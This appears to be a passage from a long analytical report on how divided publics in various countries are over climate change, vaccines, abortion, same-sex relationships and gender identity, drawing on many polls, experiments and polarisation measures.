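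Americans as a whole look more divided in Pew's polling than in Gallup's. In March 2026, 64% told Gallup they held the scientific view that human activity was the main cause of warming, a majority of nearly two to one, but only 48%, about half, told Pew the same. A likely reason is that Pew also let respondents say that there was no solid evidence of warming, as 12% did, or that they weren't sure, as 17% did.

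Majorities in both parties also support some climate policies. Kennedy and Pula report that 92% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans support American participation in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 say the government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. A language model that presented Republicans as having a single view of climate policy would be inaccurate even about the United States.

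Researchers have attributed the Republican shift to campaigns that cast doubt on climate science and to free-market beliefs. The beliefs alone can't easily explain the timing, because the party already favoured small government in the 1980s, when its supporters and Democrats held similar views on environmental spending. Something else must have made those beliefs relevant to the environment, possibly the campaigns, but these opinion surveys can't test that.

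### Is the United States exceptional?

Before the 36-country study, researchers disagreed about how far the American pattern extended. Tesler (2018) and Hornsey and colleagues (2018) found substantial ideological division over climate only in the United States, while Lewis and colleagues (2019) and Smith and Mayer (2019) found it across the English-speaking democracies.

The figures most favourable to American exceptionalism come from a 2021 survey of 17 advanced economies. Bell, Poushter and colleagues (2021), in *In Response to Climate Change*, report that 94% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives would make at least some changes to how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. That gap of 49 points was nearly twice Canada's 26, the next largest. (The survey compares people who place themselves on the left and right, which is related to party support but not the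 same as it.)

Seven of the 17 countries showed no significant gap on this question. They included France and South Korea, where many people see strong conflict between the supporters of different parties. One could infer that American politicians' choices made climate divisive, rather than party conflict or anything inherent in environmentalism.

The survey supports only part of that inference. Three of the seven countries showed no gap because they had no ideology data. Pew Research Center's *Americans are less concerned* notes that only 14 of the 17 countries have comparable ideological categories. In all 14, according to Bell and colleagues, people on the left were significantly more likely than people on the right to be concerned that climate change would harm them personally. France and South Korea are among the 14, so they were divided on concern, though not clearly on changing their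 lifestyles.

The American lead also shrinks on other questions. The table shows how many points higher the left scored than the right. The 2025 figures come from Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), a survey of 25 countries.

| Country | Willing to change lifestyle, 2021 | Concerned about personal harm, 2021 | Climate change is a major threat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
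| United States | 49 | 59 | 64 |
| Australia | 23 | 41 | 47 |
| Netherlands | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| Canada | 26 | 30 | 40 |

The United States has the largest gap on every question, but Australia is much closer to it on two of them than on lifestyle. The Netherlands has about the same gap as Canada, which doesn't fit well with the idea that this is an English-speaking pattern. Britain's gap in 2025 doesn't fit well either, because at 22 points it was smaller than those in Germany (34) and Spain (31).

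In 10 of the 14 countries in the 2021 survey, most people on the left, in the centre and on the right were concerned that climate change would harm them personally. In the United States, only 28% of conservatives were. A country can therefore have a left-right gap of 20 or 30 points even when most people on both sides are concerned.

Caldwell and colleagues found that both earlier positions, which relied on surveys from the mid-2010s or before and dealt mainly with concern, were partly right. Party supporters grew apart fastest and furthest on concern in the English-speaking countries, with the United States among the leaders. But division over paying for environmental protection grew about as fast in much of Western Europe, and faster in Finland than in the United States. The evidence best supports the view that Americans are unusually divided over how serious climate change is, but not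 that partisan division over climate policy is unique to Americans or English speakers. It is also consistent with political choices having mattered in each country.

### Since 2020

The survey programme's last environmental round was in 2020, so more recent evidence comes from studies with different questions and fewer countries. One, *Europeans' climate consciousness*, compares the European Social Survey of 2016–17 with that of 2020–22. Climate attitudes became more closely linked to party or ideology mostly in Western Europe, where concern and related attitudes rose more on the left than on the right and changed little among populist-right voters. These attitudes rose especially strongly in Central and Eastern Europe, which narrowed the gap between the two regions.

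In the long-run study, party groups seem to have moved in different directions between 1993 and 2020. Over the few years covered here, the European left and right both became more concerned, but at different rates. Both findings could be correct, since the periods and questions differ.

The share of people who called climate change a major threat fell between 2022 and 2025 in all 16 high-income countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in both years, although some of the declines were too small to be statistically significant. A fall in overall concern need not widen the division between left and right. In Australia, concern fell by similar amounts on both sides. *New global survey climate change is the top threat* (2022), a summary by the American Society of Landscape Architects, reported that 91% of the left and 47% of the right saw a major threat, a gap of 44 points. In 2025, the shares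 were 84% and 37%, a gap of 47 points.

Poland is the most likely case of a new division. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *Global climate change as a threat*, report that the share of Poles on the right who saw climate change as a major threat fell from 63% in 2022 to 40% in 2025. By 2025 the gap between left and right in Poland was 44 points, the third largest in the survey. The long-run study had found little party division over climate concern in the region. But the Polish survey switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews between 2022 and 2025, which may account for some of the fall.

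*Growing Polarisation* (Coffé, Crawley and Givens, 2026) found that ideological groups in Germany moved further apart on climate between 2016 and 2022. The data come from repeated interviews with the same people, so the change can't be due to a different sample each time. But they end a year before the German parliament passed its bitterly disputed law to phase out new oil and gas heating, so they can't show how the law affected opinion. Poushter and colleagues found a wide gap by party in 2025, when 25% of Germans with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany called climate change a major threat, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. Without the same comparison from just before the law, we can't tell how much of that gap is new.

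In September 2023, the British government delayed several net zero measures, saying that it was still committed to tackling climate change but that the costs were unacceptable. Caldwell and colleagues cite this as an example of political argument shifting from the threat of climate change to the cost of dealing with it. The share of Britons who saw climate change as a major threat fell from 75% in 2022 to 66% in 2025. But it fell by 11 points in Italy and the Netherlands over the same years, so the British fall is weak evidence that the announcement changed opinion. It also doesn't show whether party supporters moved apart.

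Parties may still affect how divided their voters are. Impakter's *Populist right voters back climate action but not at any cost* describes an analysis of surveys from 22 countries in 2020–22. Populist-right voters were less concerned about climate change than other voters. The difference tended to be larger where populist-right parties were more hostile to environmental policy, where parties paid more attention to the environment and where green parties were stronger. These are correlations, and parties may be responding to their voters as well as influencing them.

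Despite these divisions, few Europeans dismiss climate change altogether. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, compared surveys from 2020 and April 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In each country, about 10% of people or fewer said that climate change was not a big issue and required no action, although the share had risen slightly in Germany and Poland. A chatbot that told a Swede that the country was split over whether climate change mattered would be presenting a false controversy, as measured by dispersion. It could accurately say that supporters of different Swedish parties disagree about how much to pay to address it.

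AlphaGalileo's *Political representatives more polarized on climate change than their constituents* (2026) summarises a study by Kotz and colleagues, who asked politicians and citizens in eight countries whether humans are causing climate change. Right-wing representatives were more sceptical than right-wing voters, so parliamentary debate in those countries probably makes the public look more divided on the science than it is.

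## Vaccines: surveys and experiments before and after the pandemic

The climate surveys were too far apart in time to show what happened just before party supporters diverged. The timing is easier to establish for COVID-19, because governments everywhere faced similar decisions within a few months of one another and researchers could ask the same question in several countries at once.

"Division over vaccines" can refer to any of four questions: whether a vaccine is safe, whether people would take it, whether the state should require routine childhood vaccinations, and whether it should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. A public can agree on one of these and divide on another. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 84% of Americans said vaccines for diseases like measles are safe for children, while 74% said the government should require healthy children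 to have them to attend school. At least one American in ten therefore thought the vaccines were safe but did not support requiring them.

### Europe before the pandemic

European politicians who questioned vaccines before 2020 came from both left and right. Italy's Five Star Movement, which rejected the left-right distinction, and France's right-wing National Front both raised concerns about vaccine safety. The National Front also objected to compulsory childhood vaccination, and Greece's left-wing Syriza government proposed letting parents opt out of vaccinating their children. All three parties were populist, meaning they claimed to represent ordinary people against an elite.

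*Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe* (Kennedy, 2019) collected these examples and tested whether they were part of a wider pattern. It compared the populist share of the vote in 14 countries at the 2014 European Parliament elections with the results of a 2015 survey of about 1,000 people per country. Where populists did better, more people disagreed that vaccines are important for children (a correlation of 0.79) and that they are effective (0.72). The correlation with doubts about safety was weaker (0.50) and just missed statistical significance.

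National figures like these can't show that the people who voted for populists were the people who doubted vaccines. A financial crisis might turn some voters towards populist parties and make others distrust their doctors, and the two national figures would still rise together. In France, 41% of people had concerns about vaccine safety, but the National Front won 24.9% of the vote, so even if all its voters were doubters, many other doubters must have supported another party or not voted. With only 14 countries, Kennedy also had too few cases to control for other explanations. But he cites one poll of individuals, in which 28% of voters for the UK Independence Party thought the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine unsafe, compared with 6% of the general population.

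*The politics of vaccine hesitancy in Europe* (Stoeckel, Carter and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about individuals. It uses the Eurobarometer of March 2019, which interviewed 27,524 people face to face in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Its index of hesitancy combines answers to five statements, such as that vaccines protect other people as well as oneself. The index measures whether people believe in the value of vaccines, which is close to the question about safety, but not whether they support any requirement to be vaccinated.

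Position on the left-right scale made little difference. After allowing for age, education, class and other characteristics, no group on the left or right differed from the centre by more than 0.026 on the index. People with an anti-elite outlook scored 0.103 higher than those without one, and people who thought globalisation threatened their country's identity scored 0.082 higher. The largest difference, 0.407, was between people who relied mainly on the internet for information about vaccines and people who relied on health professionals.

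The measure of anti-elite views is rough. It counts anyone who disagreed that the rise of parties protesting against traditional elites was concerning, so it captures sympathy for populist parties as well as distrust. But distrust of the media was also linked to hesitancy, which supports the same interpretation. Ibrahim and colleagues found sharp divisions in anti-elite sentiment in some countries that look united on a left-right scale.

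Pooling 28 countries could also hide left-right divisions, because the patterns would partly cancel out if hesitant people were on the right in one country and on the left in another. The weak average link therefore doesn't prove that vaccines were non-partisan in every European country, but it does suggest that the American expectation that hesitant people are conservative didn't fit Europe as a whole well.

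Stoeckel and colleagues also repeated the country-level comparison and got a different result. Across all 28 countries, the correlation between populist voting and hesitancy was 0.13 and not significant. In the original 14 countries it was 0.44, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out either no link or a strong one. The newer data therefore cast doubt on a link across Europe but don't really refute one in Western Europe. The researchers suggest that a loss of trust in institutions leads some people both to vote for populists and to doubt vaccines, though a single survey can't establish which came first.

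### The American party gap

At the start of the century, American parties hardly differed on childhood vaccines. The table shows what share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards it, told Gallup that it is extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 66% | 62% | 4 |
| 2019 | 67% | 52% | 15 |
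| 2024 | 63% | 26% | 37 |
| October 2026 | about two-thirds | 27% | about 40 |

The gap had begun to open before the pandemic, but most of it dates from between 2019 and 2024, when the Republican figure halved. WWNR Radio's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026) gives the figures for 2001 and 2026, and Truthout's *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, But Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (2026) gives the Republican figure for 2019. (Truthout describes the Republican percentages as including people who answered "very important", but a total that low would be hard to reconcile with the 72% of all adults who gave one of the two answers.)

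Someone who moves from answering "extremely important" to "very important" has not turned against vaccination, so these figures overstate how many Republicans have. The fall was smaller on a question about benefits and risks. According to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Support for Key Childhood Vaccines Is Backsliding* (2025), 91% of Republicans said in 2016 that the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, and 78% said so in October 2025, compared with 92% of Democrats.

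Republicans turned against requiring the MMR vaccine more than against the vaccine itself. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republican support for requiring it in schools fell from 79% in 2019 to 52% in October 2025. The change was visible among Americans as a whole by 2023. Axios' *Public trusts childhood vaccines but support for school mandates wanes* (2023) reports that 88% still said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but 28% thought parents should be able to decide not to vaccinate, up 12 points in four years.

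Researchers can follow the division over personal willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine almost week by week. In *Politics in Public Health*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues compared vaccine refusal across American states just before Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president on 20 January 2021 and again in early February. Refusal fell in nearly every state, by over eight points in California but only about three in Texas. Before the inauguration, refusal was 0.15 points higher for each extra point of Trump's margin over Biden in a state. Afterwards, it was 0.21 points higher.

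County records of vaccinations among people aged 65 and over show a similar break. The relationship between a county's vote and its daily vaccination rate was stable until the inauguration, then shifted sharply on 23 January. In the following month, each extra point of Trump's margin was associated with a daily rate about 0.9% lower than the earlier pattern predicted. The shift was strongest between counties that had voted for the same party in every election since 2000, and almost absent among swing counties.

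The timing suggests the change of president mattered. But the data are on places, so they have the same weakness as the European country comparisons, and the vaccination programme was expanding quickly that month. Fan and colleagues controlled for vaccine supply, infections and many local characteristics, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule it out.

### American opinion in 2025 and 2026

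Party gaps in recent polls vary widely with the question asked. The last column gives the estimated share of the variance in answers that party explains, treating the two parties as equal in size and ignoring everyone else.

| Question and poll | Democrats | Republicans | Variance that party accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for diseases like measles are safe for children (Reuters/Ipsos, February 2026) | 92% | 81% | about 3% |
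| The government should require vaccination for school (Reuters/Ipsos, February 2026) | nine in ten | two-thirds | about 8% |
| Childhood vaccination is extremely important (Gallup, October 2026) | two-thirds | 27% | about 16% |
| Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children (KFF, autumn 2026) | 77% | 21% | about 31% |

The figures from KFF, an American health research organisation, appear in Erzen's *29% of MAHA Parents Say MMR Vaccine Risks Outweigh Benefits*, an article from the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense. In the same poll, 82% of adults were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children, but only half said the same of COVID-19 vaccines. Because Americans largely agree that the MMR vaccine is safe, a language model that applied the dispute about COVID-19 vaccines to it would present a false controversy even to an American user, if controversy is measured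 by the dispersion of opinion. None of these surveys tests whether models do this.

Party gaps in personal willingness are harder to compare, because people hesitate to different degrees and about different vaccines. *February 2026* (2026), a poll of 8,040 American adults, found that 62% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, reported no hesitancy about receiving vaccines. Among all adults, 40% reported no hesitancy and 18% reported a lot. Many Americans therefore have some doubts about taking vaccines, even though large majorities call the main childhood ones safe.

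The wording of a question about vaccine requirements can decide whether the public looks united or divided. In October 2026, 56% told Gallup that the government should require vaccination against diseases such as measles, and 40% said it should stay out of the decision. Support was higher, at 74% to 23%, when Reuters/Ipsos asked eight months earlier whether children should have to be vaccinated to attend school or whether unvaccinated children should be allowed in. Parents can avoid a school rule by keeping their children out of school, and "stay out of the decision" may appeal to people who dislike government interference in general.

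Estimates of Republican support for school requirements vary too. A 2025 survey by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation found 68% support (Rodriguez, 2025), while Pew Research Center found 52% a few months later. In August 2025, a YouGov survey found 51.9% of Trump voters in favour and 34.2% against (Deseret News, 2025). These differences between polls are about as large as some of the changes over time, so only repeated questions from one pollster can reliably show the trend.

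Even polls that repeat the same question leave some doubt about the latest change. The Straits Times' *Trust in measles vaccines falls in US, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) reports that 76% of Americans called the MMR vaccine safe for children in September 2026, down from 84% in May 2020, with the sharpest fall among Republicans. But the same pollster also found 84% in February 2026, so the whole eight-point drop would have happened within seven months. Trump signed an order in August to cut the number of recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, which might have changed some minds. However, KFF's figures hardly changed, from 81% in January and May to 82% in the autumn.

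### Compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in 11 countries

The best comparison of opinion on COVID-19 mandates comes from the CANDOUR survey, which Duch and colleagues ran online between November 2020 and January 2021. It covered 15,536 adults in 13 countries, before most of them could get a vaccine. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "The government should make the COVID-19 vaccine mandatory for everybody".

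Lee and Sobel (2024) used these answers to try out a new measure of polarisation in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*. Their index measures how far a public is from the most polarised one possible, in which half the people answer 0 and half answer 100. They left out Chile and Uganda, where CANDOUR had recruited people through Facebook.

To calculate it, first divide every answer by 100, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Then split the public at the median. Move everyone in the lower half down to 0 and everyone in the upper half up to 1, which is the cheapest way to turn the real public into the fully polarised one. The average distance people have to move is called the Wasserstein distance, W. The index is

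1 − 2W

The index equals 1 when nobody needs to move and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. In the invented country A, where half the people answer 2 and half answer 4 on a five-point scale, everyone has to move a quarter of the scale, so the index is 0.5. Country B also scores 0.5, because the index does not depend on party. In country C, where 95 people answer 4 and five answer 2, the index is 0.05.

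This simple version equals twice the average distance from the median, so it is a measure of dispersion. A second version squares the distances before averaging them, then takes the square root (with √2 in place of 2). Squaring gives long moves more weight, so the index is higher when camps are tight. If half of the people in the lower camp answer 0 and half answer 50, and then all of them settle on 25, the simple index stays the same, but the squared version rises because the camp has become more united. The variance would fall, which is Lee and Sobel's main objection to using it. They also repeat an earlier criticism of DiMaggio and colleagues, that kurtosis doesn't measure bimodality.

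On both versions, the United States and Britain were the most polarised of the 11 countries, and China, India and France the least. Brazil, Australia, Colombia, Canada, Italy and Spain fell in between. The order within that middle group means little because the margins of error overlap. The researchers acknowledge that any dividing line among the eight more polarised countries would be arbitrary. On the simple version, for example, Australia was significantly less polarised than the United States and Britain, but Brazil and Colombia were not.

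In the 2015 survey, France had the highest share of people with vaccine safety concerns of the 14 Western European countries, yet five years later it was among the least polarised on COVID-19 mandates. These results do not contradict each other, because the questions and the vaccines differed. A low polarisation score also does not mean that people favour the policy. French answers on mandates clustered mainly near "disagree", whereas Chinese answers clustered on both sides of the median.

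The results for India and China call for caution because online panels there probably underrepresent poorer and rural people, and some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to express strong views on what the government should do. The index also does not show whether opinion followed party in any of the 11 countries, so a high score for Britain shows only that people there disagreed strongly. For Brazil, Lee and Sobel cite other research in which supporters of the president, Jair Bolsonaro, were less favourable to vaccination than other Brazilians.

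### Proposals from politicians and experts

An experiment can test whether parties lead their voters or follow them by attributing the same proposal to different people, which is hard to do with surveys. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. The researchers surveyed 12,955 people between 3 and 20 August 2020, about 3,300 of them in the United States and between 1,484 and 1,958 in each of the other countries.

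Each person read one of two plans for distancing and lockdowns. One put public health first and lasted 18 months, and the other emphasised economic recovery and lasted six months. The researchers attributed the plan at random to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. The politicians came from the respondent's own country, such as Social Democrats or Moderates in Sweden and Democrats or Republicans in the United States. Respondents then rated their support for the plan from −3 to +3.

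Across the seven countries combined, liberals and conservatives supported a plan more when it came from their own side than when the same plan came from the other side. Plans from experts or from a coalition won wider support. The coefficient for that advantage was 0.20 overall and 0.37 in Sweden, the only country reported as significantly above average. The researchers think this is because Swedes also reacted more strongly to party labels.

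Before reading the plan, people rated how much they trusted and liked each group. Each extra point of warmth towards the group proposing the plan was associated with 0.20 points more support, or 0.25 in the United States. Warmth accounted for about 4% of the variation in support that the other factors left unexplained, so most of the disagreement had other sources. The researchers did not manipulate warmth, so they can't say that it caused the support.

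The researchers conclude that the United States was not exceptionally polarised, a conclusion about how strongly people react to political labels. This is compatible with the United States having the joint widest split on vaccine mandates in CANDOUR, because voters who respond to their parties no more than voters elsewhere can still be more divided if their parties disagree more.

Only a follow-up to the main experiment concerned vaccines. In October and November 2020, it asked 2,463 Americans whether vaccines should go to Americans first or to every country in proportion to population. It found the same effects of political labels as the main experiment. It did not test opinion on vaccine safety, willingness to be vaccinated, childhood requirements or mandates, although the effects do not seem specific to lockdowns. Flores and colleagues point out that four of the seven countries in the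 main experiment were Western and individualistic.

### Why the timing differs

These findings suggest that an issue divides countries at different times largely because their parties take opposing positions on it at different times. This fits the elite-cue explanation, which holds that most people have little time to study an unfamiliar question, so they look to politicians they trust. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, a study of Canada's response to COVID-19, summarises the theory as predicting that a prominent issue will divide the public unless politicians signal agreement.

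Canada and the United States offer a rough test of the theory, since they faced the same virus at the same time. Canadian parties broadly agreed about it in 2020. American politicians had split over it well before most people saw it as a serious threat, according to *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis*. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* reviews earlier studies and notes that party supporters' attitudes to COVID-19 diverged in the United States but apparently not in Canada. This fits the theory well, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

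One of those ways is how much party supporters already disliked each other. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, measured Americans' dislike of the other party before the pandemic. Those with the strongest dislike were more likely to treat apparently non-political aspects of the COVID-19 response as political. Existing hostility may therefore make a new issue divide people faster once parties disagree about it.

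Opinion on childhood vaccines shows that cues can also have slow or weak effects. Trump linked vaccines to autism in a tweet in 2014, yet 79% of Republicans supported school requirements for the MMR vaccine in 2019. By February 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, was health secretary, and 72% of Republicans viewed him favourably. But 81% of Republicans still said vaccines for diseases like measles are safe for children, and two-thirds supported school requirements. On a less familiar question, 55% of Republicans agreed that American children get too many vaccines they don't need, while 81% of Democrats disagreed. The theory can explain these results because it predicts that cues matter most when people have little other information, but being able to explain both strong and weak effects also makes it hard to refute.

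European evidence from before COVID-19, in 2019, linked vaccine hesitancy to distrust of elites, but hesitancy did not rise and fall with the strength of populist parties across Europe. This suggests that parties may exploit this distrust rather than create it. In the experiment, the researchers decided which politicians would endorse a plan, whereas real parties choose their positions partly based on what their voters think. The experiment therefore shows that cues from politicians can divide people in several countries, but not that they explain every real case.

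Evidence from more countries is limited. *Political polarization may affect attitudes towards vaccination* (2024) compared 23 European countries by the gap in satisfaction with the government between supporters of ruling and opposition parties. That gap accounted for 38.6% of the differences between countries in COVID-19 vaccination, but this is another country-level correlation, and general distrust could explain both. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine eligible studies, four from the United States and five from Europe.

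## Abortion, same-sex relationships and gender identity: surveys across countries

Politicians and researchers often group abortion, homosexuality and gender identity as social issues. Young and colleagues found that questions about abortion and homosexuality strongly divide people in many countries, but a public that agrees about one can be split over the other. The table shows the share of adults in eight countries who called each morally unacceptable in a 2025 survey by Evans and colleagues.

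| Country | Abortion | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 5% |
| Argentina | 53% | 19% |
| Brazil | 73% | 28% |
| United States | 47% | 39% |
| South Africa | 65% | 49% |
| South Korea | 42% | 56% |
| Turkey | 51% | 80% |
| Nigeria | 86% | 96% |

Swedes largely agree with one another about abortion and homosexuality, as do Nigerians, who hold the opposite views. Argentines and Turks are both split almost evenly over abortion, but few Argentines call homosexuality wrong and most Turks do. A country's division over abortion therefore doesn't show whether it is also divided over homosexuality, or which way it leans. None of the surveys in this section tests language models.

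### Abortion

In 2023 and 2024, Pew Research Center asked people in 27 places whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Only 8% of Nigerians said it should be legal in all or most cases, which made them almost as united against legal abortion as Swedes were for it. In Kenya, 88% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. Opinion was closely divided in Argentina, Mexico and Israel.

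People on the left were more likely than people on the right to support legal abortion in 15 of the 18 countries where Pew measured ideology. The gap was widest in the United States, at 64 points, with 94% of liberals and 30% of conservatives in favour. Differences between countries are more closely related to religion, and support tends to be lower where more people consider religion important. In Nigeria, 99% of people said religion was important in their lives, compared with 20% in Sweden. India is an exception, because 94% of Indians called religion important but 59% supported legal abortion.

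The Indian figures also depend heavily on the question and the pollster. In 2025, 67% of Indians called abortion morally unacceptable. Unless opinion had shifted sharply in two years, many of them, like some Americans, object to abortion but still want it to be legal. Ipsos' *Globally, 3 in 5 citizens say abortion should be legal*, from 2022, found that 49% of Indians wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases, the highest share in any of the 27 countries surveyed. Abortion can reasonably be called contested in India, as measured by dispersion, but it is hard to say which side is larger.

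Over the past decade, support for legal abortion has grown in India and in many of the European and Latin American countries that Pew Research Center surveyed. It has also risen in the United States, from 51% in 2015, although part of that rise may be due to Pew's switch from telephone to online interviews in 2019.

The gap between the American parties widened again between 2024 and 2026 because Republicans' support for legal abortion fell by five points, according to Hartig and colleagues. But a third of Americans said that two opposing principles both described their views at least somewhat well: that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights.

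### Same-sex relationships

Opinion on same-sex marriage varies even more between countries than opinion on abortion. In Pew Research Center's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage*, which covers 32 places, 92% of Swedes and 2% of Nigerians favoured allowing same-sex couples to marry legally.

Some people who oppose same-sex marriage would accept another form of legal recognition for couples. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 19,019 adults under 75 in 26 countries in April and May 2026 and found that support for same-sex marriage was 80% in the Netherlands, 74% in Spain, 33% in Poland and 16% in Turkey. Including people who favoured some other legal recognition, support was 85% in the Netherlands and Spain and 32% in Turkey. Average support for marriage or other recognition fell from 74% in 2021 to 69% in 2025 (Ipsos, 2025), and to 66% in 2026.

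The same people can look divided or united depending on how a question is worded. The 2026 survey included two questions about discrimination in areas such as employment and housing. One was how far people supported or opposed laws banning such discrimination against LGBT people. The other was whether lesbian, gay and bisexual people should be protected from it.

| Country | Laws banning discrimination: support–oppose | Should be protected: agree–disagree |
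|---|---|---|
| United States | 53%–22% | 77%–15% |
| Germany | 45%–21% | 74%–18% |
| South Korea | 31%–27% | 59%–31% |
| Turkey | 30%–37% | 51%–36% |

In South Korea, 42% of people took neither side on the question about laws, compared with 10% on the question about protection. Many people seem to have no firm view about a law but agree with a principle when asked. The Turkish figures also show that people can oppose same-sex marriage without wanting gay people to lose their jobs or homes.

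*Education and Issue-Based Polarization* (Lee and Tipoe, 2022) used the American General Social Survey and the European Social Survey to estimate the gap between liberals and conservatives on gay rights at each of five levels of education in 18 countries. In most of them, the gap was wider among better-educated people, and it widened most steeply in the United States. In Belgium, it grew by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale with each level, or about 12 points from the lowest level to the highest. Anyone who judged a country by its graduates would therefore tend to overestimate the gap. The study compares different people at one time, so it can't show that education causes the difference.

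Views on homosexuality can differ by gender and religion as well as by ideology. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call it morally unacceptable. Among Americans, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics call it wrong.

### American divisions and the range of world opinion

The gap between American parties may look smaller when compared with the differences between countries. Garcia-Rada and Norton (2020) made that comparison in *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective*, using a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries. The survey asked whether each of eight behaviours, including abortion and homosexuality, was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

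They measured how much two groups' answers overlap. If p_i and q_i are the shares of each group that give answer i, the overlap is

1 − ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Suppose two of five Democrats and three of five Republicans answer yes. One Republican in five would have to change their answer for the groups to match, so the overlap is 80%.

Across the eight behaviours, Democrats and Republicans overlapped by 81% on average. Of all pairs of countries, 70% were further apart than the two parties. More than half were further apart than the parties on homosexuality. Abortion divided the parties most, with an overlap of 66%, and only 42% of country pairs were further apart on it.

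One objection is that Americans hold middling views on these behaviours, which could make both parties look moderate. To address this, the researchers repeated the exercise with five free-speech questions from a 2015 survey. The parties overlapped by 92% on average, a greater overlap than 79% of country pairs had.

They conclude that American partisans resemble each other more than they resemble citizens of other countries. The calculation doesn't establish that, because it compares only whole countries, not, for example, Democrats with Canadians. Pew's later figures on whether abortion should be legal suggest otherwise. American liberals (94% in favour) are about level with Swedes (95%), while American conservatives (30%) are close to Brazilians, 70% of whom want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases. The gap between American liberals and conservatives is nearly three-quarters as large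 as the gap between Nigeria and Sweden.

The two results differ partly because liberals and conservatives are usually further apart than supporters of opposing parties, and partly because the American parties have moved apart on abortion since 2013. Neither result shows whether the party gap is larger in the United States than elsewhere, so the overlap figures are compatible with the finding that Americans are unusually divided by ideology over abortion.

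### Gender identity

Most people in most countries want transgender people to be protected from discrimination, but they disagree about particular policies. The table shows two of the statements from Ipsos's survey. One was that transgender people should be protected from discrimination in employment, housing and access to businesses. The other was that transgender teenagers should be allowed, with parental consent, to receive gender-affirming care, such as counselling and hormone replacement treatment.

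| Country | Protection, 2026: agree | Care for teenagers, 2023: agree | Care for teenagers, 2026: agree–disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 87% | 75% | 79%–12% |
| South Africa | 79% | 70% | 58%–30% |
| Japan | 63% | 65% | 57%–21% |
| Turkey | 51% | 53% | 46%–38% |
| Canada | 72% | 58% | 43%–41% |
| United States | 71% | 45% | 40%–48% |
| Sweden | 79% | 51% | 39%–48% |
| Britain | 74% | 47% | 37%–46% |

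Sweden ranks near the top internationally for acceptance of abortion and same-sex marriage, but Swedes are split over care for transgender teenagers, and a smaller share of people support it in Sweden than in Turkey. Ranking countries from liberal to conservative by their views on homosexuality would therefore put Sweden and Turkey in the wrong order on this issue.

The Turkish figure calls for some caution because the question mentions both counselling and hormones. Someone who approved of counselling but not hormones could reasonably answer either way. If people in different countries had different treatments in mind, part of the difference in their answers would come from the question.

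Agreement with this statement fell in all 26 countries except Thailand between 2023 and 2026. A majority agreed in 23 countries in 2023 but in only 12 in 2026. Support for letting transgender athletes compete according to their gender identity was lower, and the average across 23 countries fell from 32% in 2021 to 22% in 2026. In nearly every country, most people who took a side opposed it, so a country can be divided over treatment for teenagers but much less divided over sport.

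All these figures are national totals. They show how opinion is dispersed but not whether it follows party.

### Questions that stopped or started dividing a country

Irish voters legalised divorce in a 1995 referendum by 50.3% to 49.7%. In 2019, 82% voted to make it easier to obtain. The two referendums asked different questions and had different turnouts, but the 2019 result would have been unlikely if voters were still evenly split over whether divorce should be legal.

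Kenyan opinion on divorce has also moved, though less decisively. The share of Kenyans who called it morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, according to Evans and colleagues. Opinion is no longer close to evenly split, but it isn't clearly settled either. About 80% of Kenyans still called abortion and homosexuality unacceptable in 2025.

Gender identity may be a newly divisive question in Britain, where politicians and courts have argued about it publicly. In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that "woman" in the country's equality law refers to biological sex. The share of Britons who thought transgender people should be allowed to use single-sex facilities matching their gender identity fell from 40% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, the lowest of the 26 countries in the Ipsos survey. Support for gender-affirming care for teenagers fell from 47% in 2023 to 44% in 2024 and 37%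 in 2025, where it remained in 2026. Support for protecting transgender people from discrimination fell much less, from 77% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. The British dispute is therefore mainly about facilities and treatment, not discrimination by employers or landlords.

Agreement with care for teenagers fell in 23 of the 26 countries between 2024 and 2025 and rose in none, so much of the fall in Britain probably came from causes that were not specific to Britain, rather than from the ruling. British opinion also seems to have been fairly evenly divided already in 2023, when just under half agreed.

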